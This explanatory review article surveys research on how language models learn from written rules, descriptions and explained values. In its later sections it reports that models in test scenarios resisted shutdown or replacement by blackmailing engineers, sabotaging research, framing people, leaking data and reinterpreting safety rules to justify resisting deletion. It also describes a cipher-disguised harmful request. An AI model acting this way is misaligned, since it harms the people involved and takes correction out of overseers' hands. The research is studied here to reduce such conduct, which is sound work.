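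The models usually had the information they needed but overlooked or misapplied it. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced the requirements back to the material and found that 71.6% corresponded to an explicit statement, while only 2.0% rested on an implicit example. In one case, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery and told Gemini 3 Pro to skip the safety checks by using a command that didn't exist. The model correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the manual required.

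*CL-bench* also compares stated rules with rules that the model has to infer. Models solved an average of 11.8% of the tasks that involved finding laws in data or working in a simulated environment, about six points lower than for the rest. Dou and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of induction. The evidence for this is mixed, because these tasks had longer materials and all the models did worse with longer materials. GPT-5.1 also solved 31.1% of the tasks that used experimental data, more than its overall average, while tasks in simulated environments were among the hardest.

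Newer models are better at learning from a rulebook. The research group Epoch AI tests this by giving agents the rules of an obscure board game, which define the legal moves but don't explain how to play well. The agents play ten games and keep notes, and only the last two games count. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little sign of learning. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, leading models have scored above the median human player on average since the release of GPT-6 Astra. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten games than with two. It had the complete rules in both cases, so the improvement came from experience.

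### Improving the prompt instead of the weights

A model can also turn its experience into written rules for later use. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automated this. The method starts with a short prompt and has a model attempt a few tasks. A language model then reads the attempts, their scores and any comments, such as error messages, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, the method keeps it and tests it on more tasks. It then revises several promising prompts, including any that are best on just one task, so that it doesn't get stuck refining a single idea.

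The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. GRPO learns from the score of each attempt, while GEPA can also use the reasons for a failure. Both methods started from the same model, Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Original prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
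| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Delegating requests without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. GEPA's largest gains were on the two document-search tasks, where a good strategy is easy to write down. Its prompt for the first task includes an instruction to look for related topics that the first document didn't cover. Reinforcement learning was better at competition mathematics, perhaps because skill at solving hard problems is harder to put into a few sentences of advice.

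GEPA worked better than having models write their own skill files, although a model wrote the text in both cases. GEPA tested every revision on scored tasks, while the models wrote their skill files before attempting the task. Written rules can also transfer between models. The prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised the average score of a stronger model, GPT-4.1 Mini, by nine points.

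The same study also tested MIPROv2, an older optimiser that can write instructions alone or select solved examples to go with them. With GPT-4.1 Mini, including examples raised its average score only from 57.1 to 58.7. They added 20 points on the questions that need several documents but lowered the score on the privacy task by more than eight. GEPA's instructions alone averaged 65.2, in prompts up to nine times shorter. On the document questions they scored 69.0, against 58.0 for MIPROv2 with examples, so good instructions could replace the examples there. Agrawal and colleagues note that earlier studies had often favoured examples, and they attribute the change mainly to models' improved ability to follow instructions.

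### Ambiguity and conflict

A rule is enough when the model knows what its words refer to and can already do the task. An agent told to "use uv" doesn't need a demonstration. An example is more useful when the rule could mean two things. Agrawal and colleagues produced such a case when they ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt mixed facts about honey and sleeping dolphins with the usual instruction about how to present the final answer. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, and most replies ended with the instruction's placeholder, the words "final answer" in angle brackets, instead of a number. One solved problem would have shown what belonged there, although the researchers didn't try this.

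GEPA's successful prompts use examples in a similar way. The prompt for document questions has a rule to search for broader topics, followed by an example in which the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region. The model should then search for the region. The example makes the word "broader" precise, and the rule shows which feature of the example matters.

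None of these experiments put a rule and contradictory examples in the same prompt, so they don't show which the model would follow. They do show how well instructions override a model's existing habits. When Lim and Lim asked for letters or Roman numerals, many models answered with ordinary numbers, even after three examples of the right format. Untuned versions of the models were similarly sensitive to the kind of label, which suggests that the habit came from pretraining. In *SkillsBench*, by contrast, written guidance sometimes overrode a habit that would have worked better.

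Written rules can also conflict. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex joins the instruction files from a project's main folder and its subfolders into one text, with the most specific file last. Only this order indicates which file should take precedence. A developer who wants a rule for one folder to override the general rule would be safer saying so in the file. Likewise, an author who includes an example that breaks a rule should mark it as an exception.

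## Can a model learn to do something by training on a description of it?

A model has to process a rule in its prompt for every request, so developers have a reason to move rules that seldom change into the weights. One way is to fine-tune the model on a document that states the rule. If the gardening company does this with its written definition, gradient descent makes the words of the definition more probable, so the model becomes more likely to continue "Pages about botanical gardens" with "do not count". But this training does not reward the model for reading a botanical garden's visitor page and answering "not gardening".

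Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, express the difference as two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decl}} = -\log P_\theta(s \mid c) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{exec}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid c, x)$$

Here $s$ is the text of an instruction, $c$ is a cue that identifies it, such as its name, $x$ is an input and $y$ is the correct output. One of their instructions is a short Python function called Blaankle, which doubles a number and drops any minus sign. The declarative loss, on the left, is low if the model can reproduce the code when asked for Blaankle, and the execution loss, on the right, is low if it answers 6 when asked for the Blaankle of −3. Training on the code lowers only the declarative loss directly, and the question is when, if ever, it also lowers the execution loss.

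### Chatbots that a model has only read about

A model that learns to do something from a description in its training data is using out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines this as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning without that reasoning appearing in the context window (the text the model is processing). For example, a model might have to answer immediately when asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. To answer "Camilo José Cela", it has to combine two facts from its training without writing down "1989".

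Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model trained on a description of a behaviour could then perform it. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with its international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of their replies, and then asked it to answer questions as each one. The prompt gave the chatbot's name but not its habit, and the model had to answer without first writing out its reasoning.

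After training on 300 copies of each description, the model behaved correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference Berglund and colleagues attribute to noise in the marking. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Demonstrations of other chatbots' habits made no difference without the paraphrases. Berglund and colleagues do not establish why paraphrases matter so much. One plausible reason is that a model can memorise a repeated sentence as a string of words, while 300 different sentences have little in common except the fact they state.

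The models remembered the descriptions much better than they acted on them. Even the smallest models learned to recall what a chatbot does when asked in a new way, but larger models were better at behaving as described. Accuracy fell further, to 9% for the best model, when the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so that the model had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German".

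A description can still have a large effect if the model can use it in later training. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to write film reviews as Pangolin. It earned up to one point for a positive tone and ten points for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. A model already trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon wrote 88% of its reviews in German. A model trained on the same material without those descriptions never learned to earn the bonus, and its reward levelled off at about a tenth of the first model's.

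*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) found something similar with GPT-4o, a much stronger model. After training only on descriptions of invented chatbots, it could name at least one of them from a sample of its replies. It also showed more of a chatbot's characteristic behaviour when the researchers later trained it towards that behaviour.

### Learning how instructions map to behaviour

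GPT-3 could already write German, so the Pangolin descriptions only had to trigger an existing ability. Cook and colleagues set a harder test, using procedures that were new to the model. They generated Python functions at random from loops, conditions and arithmetic, and gave them invented names. In the main experiments, half of the 200 functions came with worked examples, 30 for each function. For the other half, they trained the model on only the code, then tested whether it could run those functions.

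Their method separates learning how instructions work from learning any particular instruction. It has two versions, which differ in what comes first.

| Curriculum | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Code for 100 functions, with worked examples | Code for 100 new functions |
| Retroactive | Code for all 200 functions | Worked examples for 100 of them |

In the proactive version, the model first trains on many pairs of code and behaviour, and learns that a function's code predicts its outputs. When it then trains on new code, the weight changes that make the code more probable also tend to make the right outputs more probable. In the retroactive version, the model first memorises code that it can't run. Practice with half of the functions then changes weights that all the functions share, so the model can also run some of the code it hasn't practised.

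After training with the proactive curriculum, the model Qwen3-14B answered correctly 37% of the time on functions it had seen only as code. Before training it scored zero, because the functions' names were invented. Either stage alone produced little or no success. The retroactive curriculum also worked, especially when the second stage used reinforcement learning. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model at first memorised the worked examples and took longer to generalise to the other functions.

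The order of the material may mainly reduce the amount of training needed, rather than make learning possible. Cook and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on all the material mixed together. As they repeated the code more often, with varied wording around it, the results approached those of the proactive curriculum. They suggest that in a mixture, the early training steps on code are wasted because the model hasn't yet learned how code relates to outputs.

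Cook and colleagues found that a single instruction could replace up to 100 worked examples. They gave some models the code of a new function and others a growing number of examples of it. Both groups had been through the first stage, so the comparison is fair for a model that has already learned to use instructions. But the first stage itself uses 100 functions with 30 examples each, or 3,000 examples. If each instruction saves 100 examples, a developer starting from nothing would have to teach about 30 new functions by instruction to save as many examples as the first stage used.

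Models learned the functions better from Python than from equivalent English descriptions, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Cook and colleagues suggest this is because prose is more ambiguous and long-winded, and because pretraining may have made models better at reasoning from code. Wording mattered, as it did for the chatbots, and the method depended on varying the requests that introduced each piece of code. Models were also more accurate when they could write out intermediate steps, although larger models had some success without them.

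Cook and colleagues also tested the method on 200 artificial grammars they wrote, which specify such things as whether the verb comes before its object and whether adjectives follow nouns. The model saw example sentences for half of the grammars and only the formal rules for the rest. After the proactive curriculum, it could write valid sentences in the grammars it had seen only as rules, without writing out any reasoning, far more often than random word choice would. After either stage alone, it did about as well as random choice.

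Simard and colleagues compared a learning algorithm to a compiler, and Cook and colleagues make the same comparison for turning an instruction into weights. This process is still unreliable, since a model trained on a function's code runs the function less accurately than a model with the code in its prompt.

The transfer also works in the opposite direction, from examples to a description. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on input-output pairs from an unnamed function. The model could then write the function in Python, invert it and combine it with others, although it had never been given a definition of it. This worked for simple functions such as $x+14$ and $3x+2$.

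### Correcting a skewed set of examples

A description can also cover cases that are rare among the examples. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and a shift of 13 is by far the best known. If 90% of the training examples use that shift, a model can get 90% of them right by always moving letters 13 places, so training does little to make it learn the general method. A program that implements the cipher describes the general method directly, because it takes the shift as a variable and treats every value the same way.

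Cook and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on three new variations of well-known ciphers. Models trained on examples with an uneven mix of shifts did well on the common shifts and worse on others. Models trained first on ordinary programming problems and then on the ciphers' code were much less sensitive to the choice of shift. Models trained on both the code and the uneven examples did best. Cook and colleagues conclude that the code reduced the bias, while the examples gave the model practice in carrying out the procedure.

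This result is encouraging for anyone who can state a rule but has only an unbalanced set of examples. However, the code agreed with the examples, which were all correct, and only added information about the shifts they underrepresented.

### When statements and examples disagree

Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, studied what happens when statements and examples in the training data conflict. They fine-tuned a small Llama chat model on conversations in which an assistant helps with broken objects, such as a chair, but refuses to give medical advice about, for example, an infected ear. The training data also included statements that the assistant should answer questions about certain other body parts, which never came up in the conversations. The statements therefore told the model to answer questions that it would refuse if it followed the pattern in the examples.

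The statements had a measurable but tiny effect. They raised the log-odds that the model would begin its answer with "Sure" rather than "Sorry" by 0.58, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Meinke and Evans compare this to a rise from 1% to 3%, but a shift of 0.58 takes 1% to just under 2%. Either way, the model would still refuse almost every time.

A second experiment compared models of different sizes, using short profiles of teachers as the examples. In one version, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women. The data also included statements about countries that had no profiles, for example that nearly all the teachers in Italy are women. A model that followed the pattern for Europe would give a 20% probability that an Italian teacher is a woman, while one that followed the statement would give about 90%. The last column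 below shows the probability that each measured shift would produce in a model that starts at 20%.

| Model | Weights | Shift in log-odds | Result from a start of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.4 billion | 0.31 | 25% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 23% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.52 | 30% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1.46 | 52% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.99 | 40% |

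The largest GPT-3 model has more than 400 times as many weights as the smallest, but statements affected it less than twice as much. Statements affected the smaller Llama model more than any of the others, so differences between the two families mattered more than size.

Meinke and Evans also checked whether the models were just associating the words "Italy" and "female". They asked about capital cities instead of countries, wrote statements that mentioned only cities, and replaced "female" with "women". The effects were usually smaller but mostly still significant. When the profiles gave a teacher's name before their gender, the statements still influenced whether the model chose a man's or a woman's name. The models were therefore responding to more than matching words.

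The influence of a statement also depends on how accurate similar statements have been. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news outlets, along with demonstrations that agreed with one outlet more often than the other. When the more reliable outlet was right in three quarters of cases, GPT-3 gave that outlet's description 92% of the time for chatbots that had no demonstrations. This tested recall, and early attempts to test whether the model would also act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

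Later experiments have found clearer effects of statements, but under different conditions. In Cook and colleagues' experiments, larger models were better at running unseen functions, but the models had been trained to connect instructions with behaviour, and no examples contradicted the code. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested simpler inferences, such as concluding that $a<c$ after training on $a<b$ and $b<c$. Models mostly did better than chance but weren't consistent. Evans notes that the 2023 studies used much weaker models than today's, so their low scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. They are better evidence that fine-tuning on a statement doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. The next section covers documents about a model's own values, which developers now use in training.

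### The reversal curse

The order of words in a statement affects what a model can learn from it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When they asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When they gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first and the question gave the description, the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

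The failure also occurs with instructions. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer", along with many examples of the instructions being followed. On questions whose instructions came without examples, the models gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time. When the instructions instead had the form "Answer with this answer when you see this question", accuracy was below 7%, which is probably no better than chance.

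The practical lesson for the gardening company is to describe the page before giving the label, because a classifier receives the page and then has to produce the label. "A page about bonsai counts as gardening" is probably a safer training sentence than "Gardening includes bonsai", which puts the label first. The reversed statement also has to be valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always preserve its meaning. For example, swapping the halves of "bonsai is gardening" produces the false statement "gardening is bonsai".

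Researchers disagree about the cause of the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reviews explanations that include asymmetric weights, tangled representations of concepts, and training models to predict the next word. It reports a remedy that only requires adding to the training data. In an earlier remedy, *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names and similar phrases intact in the reversed text. They found large improvements on reversed questions. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in a collection the size of the internet.

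A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still not have a single concept of that fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained to predict words hidden in different positions. These models could answer reversed questions only if training had at some point required them to predict the item the question asks for. Their internal representations suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries.

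### The same text in the prompt and in the weights

Models have no such difficulty when the fact is in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a collection of statements with putting the same collection in its prompt. In both cases, the model then had to answer questions that required some inference.

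On questions about the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*, the model scored close to 100% with the statements in its prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning. The questions offered a choice of names, and the fine-tuned model always chose one it had learned to produce in training, whatever the description. The model also did better with the statements in its prompt on syllogisms, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on these, perhaps because some correct conclusions follow from simple associations between words.

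The gap was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of real animals and objects, replaced the words with invented ones, and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. After fine-tuning on the articles, the model could answer some reversed questions. Related facts may have helped, since a model that has learned that birds include eagles might work out that an eagle is a bird from a separate statement that eagles have wings. The hardest questions were about categories for which the articles gave only one fact, and putting the articles in the prompt hardly helped with those.

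Other results are also more favourable to fine-tuning. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some questions with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. In a preliminary test, the model had to learn an invented mathematical procedure from worked examples. Putting the examples in the prompt worked better when there were few of them, but fine-tuning improved steadily as the number grew. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, had argued that comparisons were unfair to fine-tuning because they used models of different sizes. When they used the same models and the same number of examples for both methods, they found that fine-tuned models could generalise well to unfamiliar kinds of data. They studied how models learn tasks from examples, so their results don't contradict the finding that fine-tuning makes poor use of statements.

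*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation, which is that training a language model mostly stores what helps with the prediction at hand. Rats, by contrast, can learn things that are of no use to them at the time. In experiments from the 1920s onwards, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it, but when they were hungry later, they went straight to the food. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" learns to produce "Aristotle" after "Plato taught", but it doesn't get better at saying who taught Aristotle. With the whole sentence in its prompt, it can answer both who Plato taught and who taught Aristotle.

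### Drawing out the consequences before training

If training stores only what a text makes explicit, one remedy is to add what the text implies before training. In their comparison of prompts and fine-tuning, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model do this. For single sentences, the model wrote rephrasings and reversals, so "trillips are taller than zax" also produced "zax are shorter than trillips". For whole documents, it was given the full collection in its prompt and wrote down what followed from each document combined with the others. Fine-tuning on the expanded material raised the score on the invented celebrities from near zero to about the level reached with the statements in the prompt. On several other tests, this fine-tuning did better than putting the material in the prompt.

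This uses the strength of each method, because the model draws the inferences while the text is in its context and fine-tuning then stores them. Splitting the expanded documents into separate sentences for training also helped. When a document repeats a point, the earlier versions make the later ones easy to predict, so the model may learn less from the later ones.

A developer still has to guess which consequences will matter. For the gardening definition, a model could generate verdicts on hundreds of kinds of page but might miss a pruning class at a botanical garden. *Latent learning* recommends retrieval as an alternative, which means finding the relevant training document when a question arises and adding it to the prompt. In its experiments, retrieval helped with many of the failures, including reversals, but the system always supplied the right document, which a practical system would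 have to find itself.

### Training on the behaviour that a text produces

Another remedy changes the loss. In context distillation, one copy of a model, the teacher, has the text in its prompt, and another copy, the student, doesn't. Training adjusts the student until it responds as the teacher does. In the version in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes a response $y$ to a request $x$, and training lowers the sum

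$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\big\|\; P_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $c$ is the text, $P_\theta$ and $P_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. The student never has to reproduce the text. If the text is the gardening definition and the request contains a visitor page, the student gets closer to the teacher by answering "not gardening".

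*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) uses documents instead of a set of requests. It splits each document between two sentences and gives the teacher all the text before the split. It then trains the student, which isn't given that text, to match the teacher's predictions for the next sentence.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) suggests that standing instructions, such as safety prompts, are good candidates for this training because they otherwise have to stay in the prompt whenever the model is in use. However, according to *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), each new text normally requires its own training run, which is too slow for interactive use. The paper proposes learning a single general mapping to replace these runs.

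Context distillation also depends on a teacher that can follow the text, because a model that misapplies a rule in its prompt will pass on the same mistakes. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) addresses this with a stronger model as the teacher. Written procedures for scientific tasks helped a model with 27 billion weights, but one with 9 billion couldn't reliably apply them. The researchers had the larger model solve problems with the procedures in its prompt, then trained the smaller one on the solutions, so the procedures reached it only as worked examples. The smaller model improved without having the procedures in its prompt, and did better than when it trained on solutions written without them. It gained least on problems that required broader reasoning about numerical methods or close attention to a specification.

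## Do principles and reasons generalise further than demonstrations of good behaviour?

The rule "Leave out botanical gardens" doesn't settle whether a page advertising a pruning class at a botanical garden counts as gardening. Suppose the owner adds a reason: the software serves people who want to grow things themselves. Those people could use a pruning class, so the page belongs, even though the owner never thought of it. A reason can cover cases beyond those the rule names, including ones nobody foresaw, if the learner can work out what follows from it.

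Companies that develop language models have this problem on a larger scale, because they can't list every situation in which a model must behave well. They can train the model on demonstrations of good behaviour, give it rules, or explain the values behind the rules. In 2026, several research teams tried these methods and tested the models in situations unlike their training data. Where a team combined explanations with demonstrations, the combination usually did best, but the explanations were rarely the only change.

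### Explicit rules and explained values

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. A few hard rules, mostly prohibitions, apply whatever a user or developer asks for. A larger number of defaults, on matters such as tone, apply unless someone asks for something else. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company writes so much down. It says "be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". Explicit rules make a model more predictable, and people can check a surprising answer against them to see whether it is a fault.

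OpenAI doesn't expect more intelligent models to make the rules unnecessary. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it can't determine which trade-offs between values are acceptable. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide what to refuse, and people would have nothing specific to debate.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies more on explanation. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept that clear rules are transparent, make violations easy to spot and make the model harder to manipulate. But rules "often fail to anticipate every situation", and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. They also worry about what else a model might learn from a rule. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional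 topics, even when this doesn't help the person, might infer that it cares more about "covering myself" than "meeting the needs of the person", and behave that way elsewhere. This is another case of underdetermination, because the same recommendation could come from a caring adviser or a self-protective one.

Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it changed the format because it now thinks models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways.

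Lawyers make a similar distinction between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* summarises an article that describes the constitution as mostly broad standards. But the two companies' positions overlap. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions and favours rules where mistakes would be severe. OpenAI includes reasons and worked examples in its Model Spec, and expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on dispositions that rules can't fully capture. In one Model Spec example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good response provides the plan, and the bad one first asks the user to justify the business ethically.

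OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people, while Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude. In either case, the model still has to learn the document's contents.

### Training a model to reason from a written policy

In older methods of safety training, a written policy guides whoever judges the model's responses, but the model never receives the policy. It has to infer the policy from the judgements, like a classifier trained on labels. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) found that a model trained directly to refuse harmful requests relies on superficial shortcuts, which fail on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

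OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the model the text of the policy. The developers start with a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought, but that has had no safety training. They then take the following steps:

1. They put a request and the relevant part of the policy in the prompt, and the model reasons about the policy and answers.
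2. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor responses.
3. The developers delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, the reasoning and the answers.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a model that can consult the policy.

The first three steps resemble context distillation, except that the training data include the reasoning. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the model learns both what the policy contains and how to apply it, and can later recall the relevant part without having it in the prompt.

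In OpenAI's sample case, a user asks how a pornographic website can take payments that the police can't trace. The user disguises the request with a shift cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the message in its chain of thought, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses. A model that had only learned to recognise the wording of harmful requests could easily miss this one.

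OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that look suspicious. The comparison can't show how much of o1's advantage came from the policy, because o1 also had more opportunity to reason before answering. OpenAI now says that the method helps but is "not a complete solution", since a model can still give the right answers in training for unintended reasons.

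### Two models that like the same cheese

Deliberative alignment teaches a policy through solved cases. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining, in which the model trains on documents about how it should behave and why. A language model writes these documents, which include memos, research reports and blog posts. The model is then fine-tuned on demonstrations, with the aim that it will interpret them in light of the documents.

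Li and colleagues first tested the idea with deliberately ambiguous demonstrations, in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might like affordable things, things associated with America, or just certain cheeses. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of a small Llama model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

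The first model went on to prefer cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so the demonstrations also contributed.

Like the owner's sentence about botanical gardens, the cheese documents selected one of the explanations that already fitted the examples. This is easier than contradicting the pattern in the examples, as the statements in Meinke and Evans's experiments did. Those statements had only small effects.

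The wording of the documents also mattered. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* reports that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that it wasn't enough for both to appear in the same training data.

### An email agent about to be replaced

The same researchers then tried midtraining on a more serious problem. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning demonstrations were short conversations with a single question and answer, while the test involved long documents and tools.

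Li and colleagues compared midtraining followed by fine-tuning with a baseline modelled on deliberative alignment. The baseline used demonstrations with written reasoning but no documents. These are the average rates of harmful conduct for two open models, each with 32 billion weights.

| Model | Before training | Demonstrations with reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 68% | 48% | 5% |
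| Qwen3 | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to these results. Models trained on the documents also did better than the baseline when their demonstrations contained no chain of thought. Li and colleagues consider this useful because developers may want to monitor a model's reasoning for problems, and training directly on that reasoning could make it less revealing.

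The baseline is weaker than OpenAI's full method because it includes the fine-tuning stage but not the reinforcement learning. The specification was also closely matched to the test. It explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The model therefore had to apply a lesson about self-preservation in an unfamiliar setting, which is easier than deriving the right conduct from a general principle that doesn't mention self-preservation.

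The advantage shrank when there were enough demonstrations. The researchers varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result, although this doesn't count the documents themselves. At the top of the range, Qwen3 almost never misbehaved when the demonstrations included reasoning, with or without documents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that midtraining may add little to heavy training on reasoning. But both methods scored near zero on this test, so a harder one might still show a difference.

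In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader also pointed out that a model which already has an identity might treat the documents as a description of behaviour to put on for its trainers. The researchers normally use the documents before the model has learned to be an assistant, but for the email tests they used models that had already been through instruction tuning, to see whether the method would work on the kind of models people actually use.

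### Are reasons better than more rules?

A specification with reasons is usually longer than a list of rules, so it might work better just because it contains more guidance. To test this, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications based on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added the reasons for each rule. The third divided each rule into many narrower rules, and was as long as the second. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

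Both longer specifications reduced harmful conduct in the email tests, so extra rules helped as well as reasons. The clearest difference was in what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify causing harm. For example, a model might resist its own deletion on the grounds that deletion is irreversible and a rule forbids irreversible actions. The table shows how often such reasoning appeared.

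| Specification | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with more specific sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The result for Qwen2.5 is what the argument for explained values predicts, since a model that has learned that the rule exists to keep people in control is less likely to use it against them. The sub-rules were less effective, perhaps because each one gives the model more wording to reinterpret. The problem was rare in Qwen3 to begin with, so the difference between 2% and 0% is only weak evidence of an effect.

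The Decoder reports that concrete guidance did better in the study than general principles such as "behave like an ethical human". The study therefore gives some support to OpenAI's view that a value needs detail before it can guide decisions, as well as to Anthropic's view that rules need reasons.

### Resisting temptation, with and without an explanation

Li worked in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which was studying the same kind of misconduct in its own models. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 and other companies' models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had been conversations without tools, so the model hadn't learned how to behave when it could act by itself.

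The main experiments used three tests of whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime when tempted. Without further training, it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first used Claude to generate scenarios much like the tests. They kept about 10,000 responses in which it resisted the temptation and trained the model on them. This only lowered the rate at which the model gave in during the tests to 15%.

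They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, and deleted the instruction before training. In the best version, they told the model to acknowledge its uncertainty, oppose deception, be open about rules it thinks unjust and leave final decisions to humans. The new responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. The reasoning was in the text addressed to the user, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate chain of thought. The results were similar when they repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every data set, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference.

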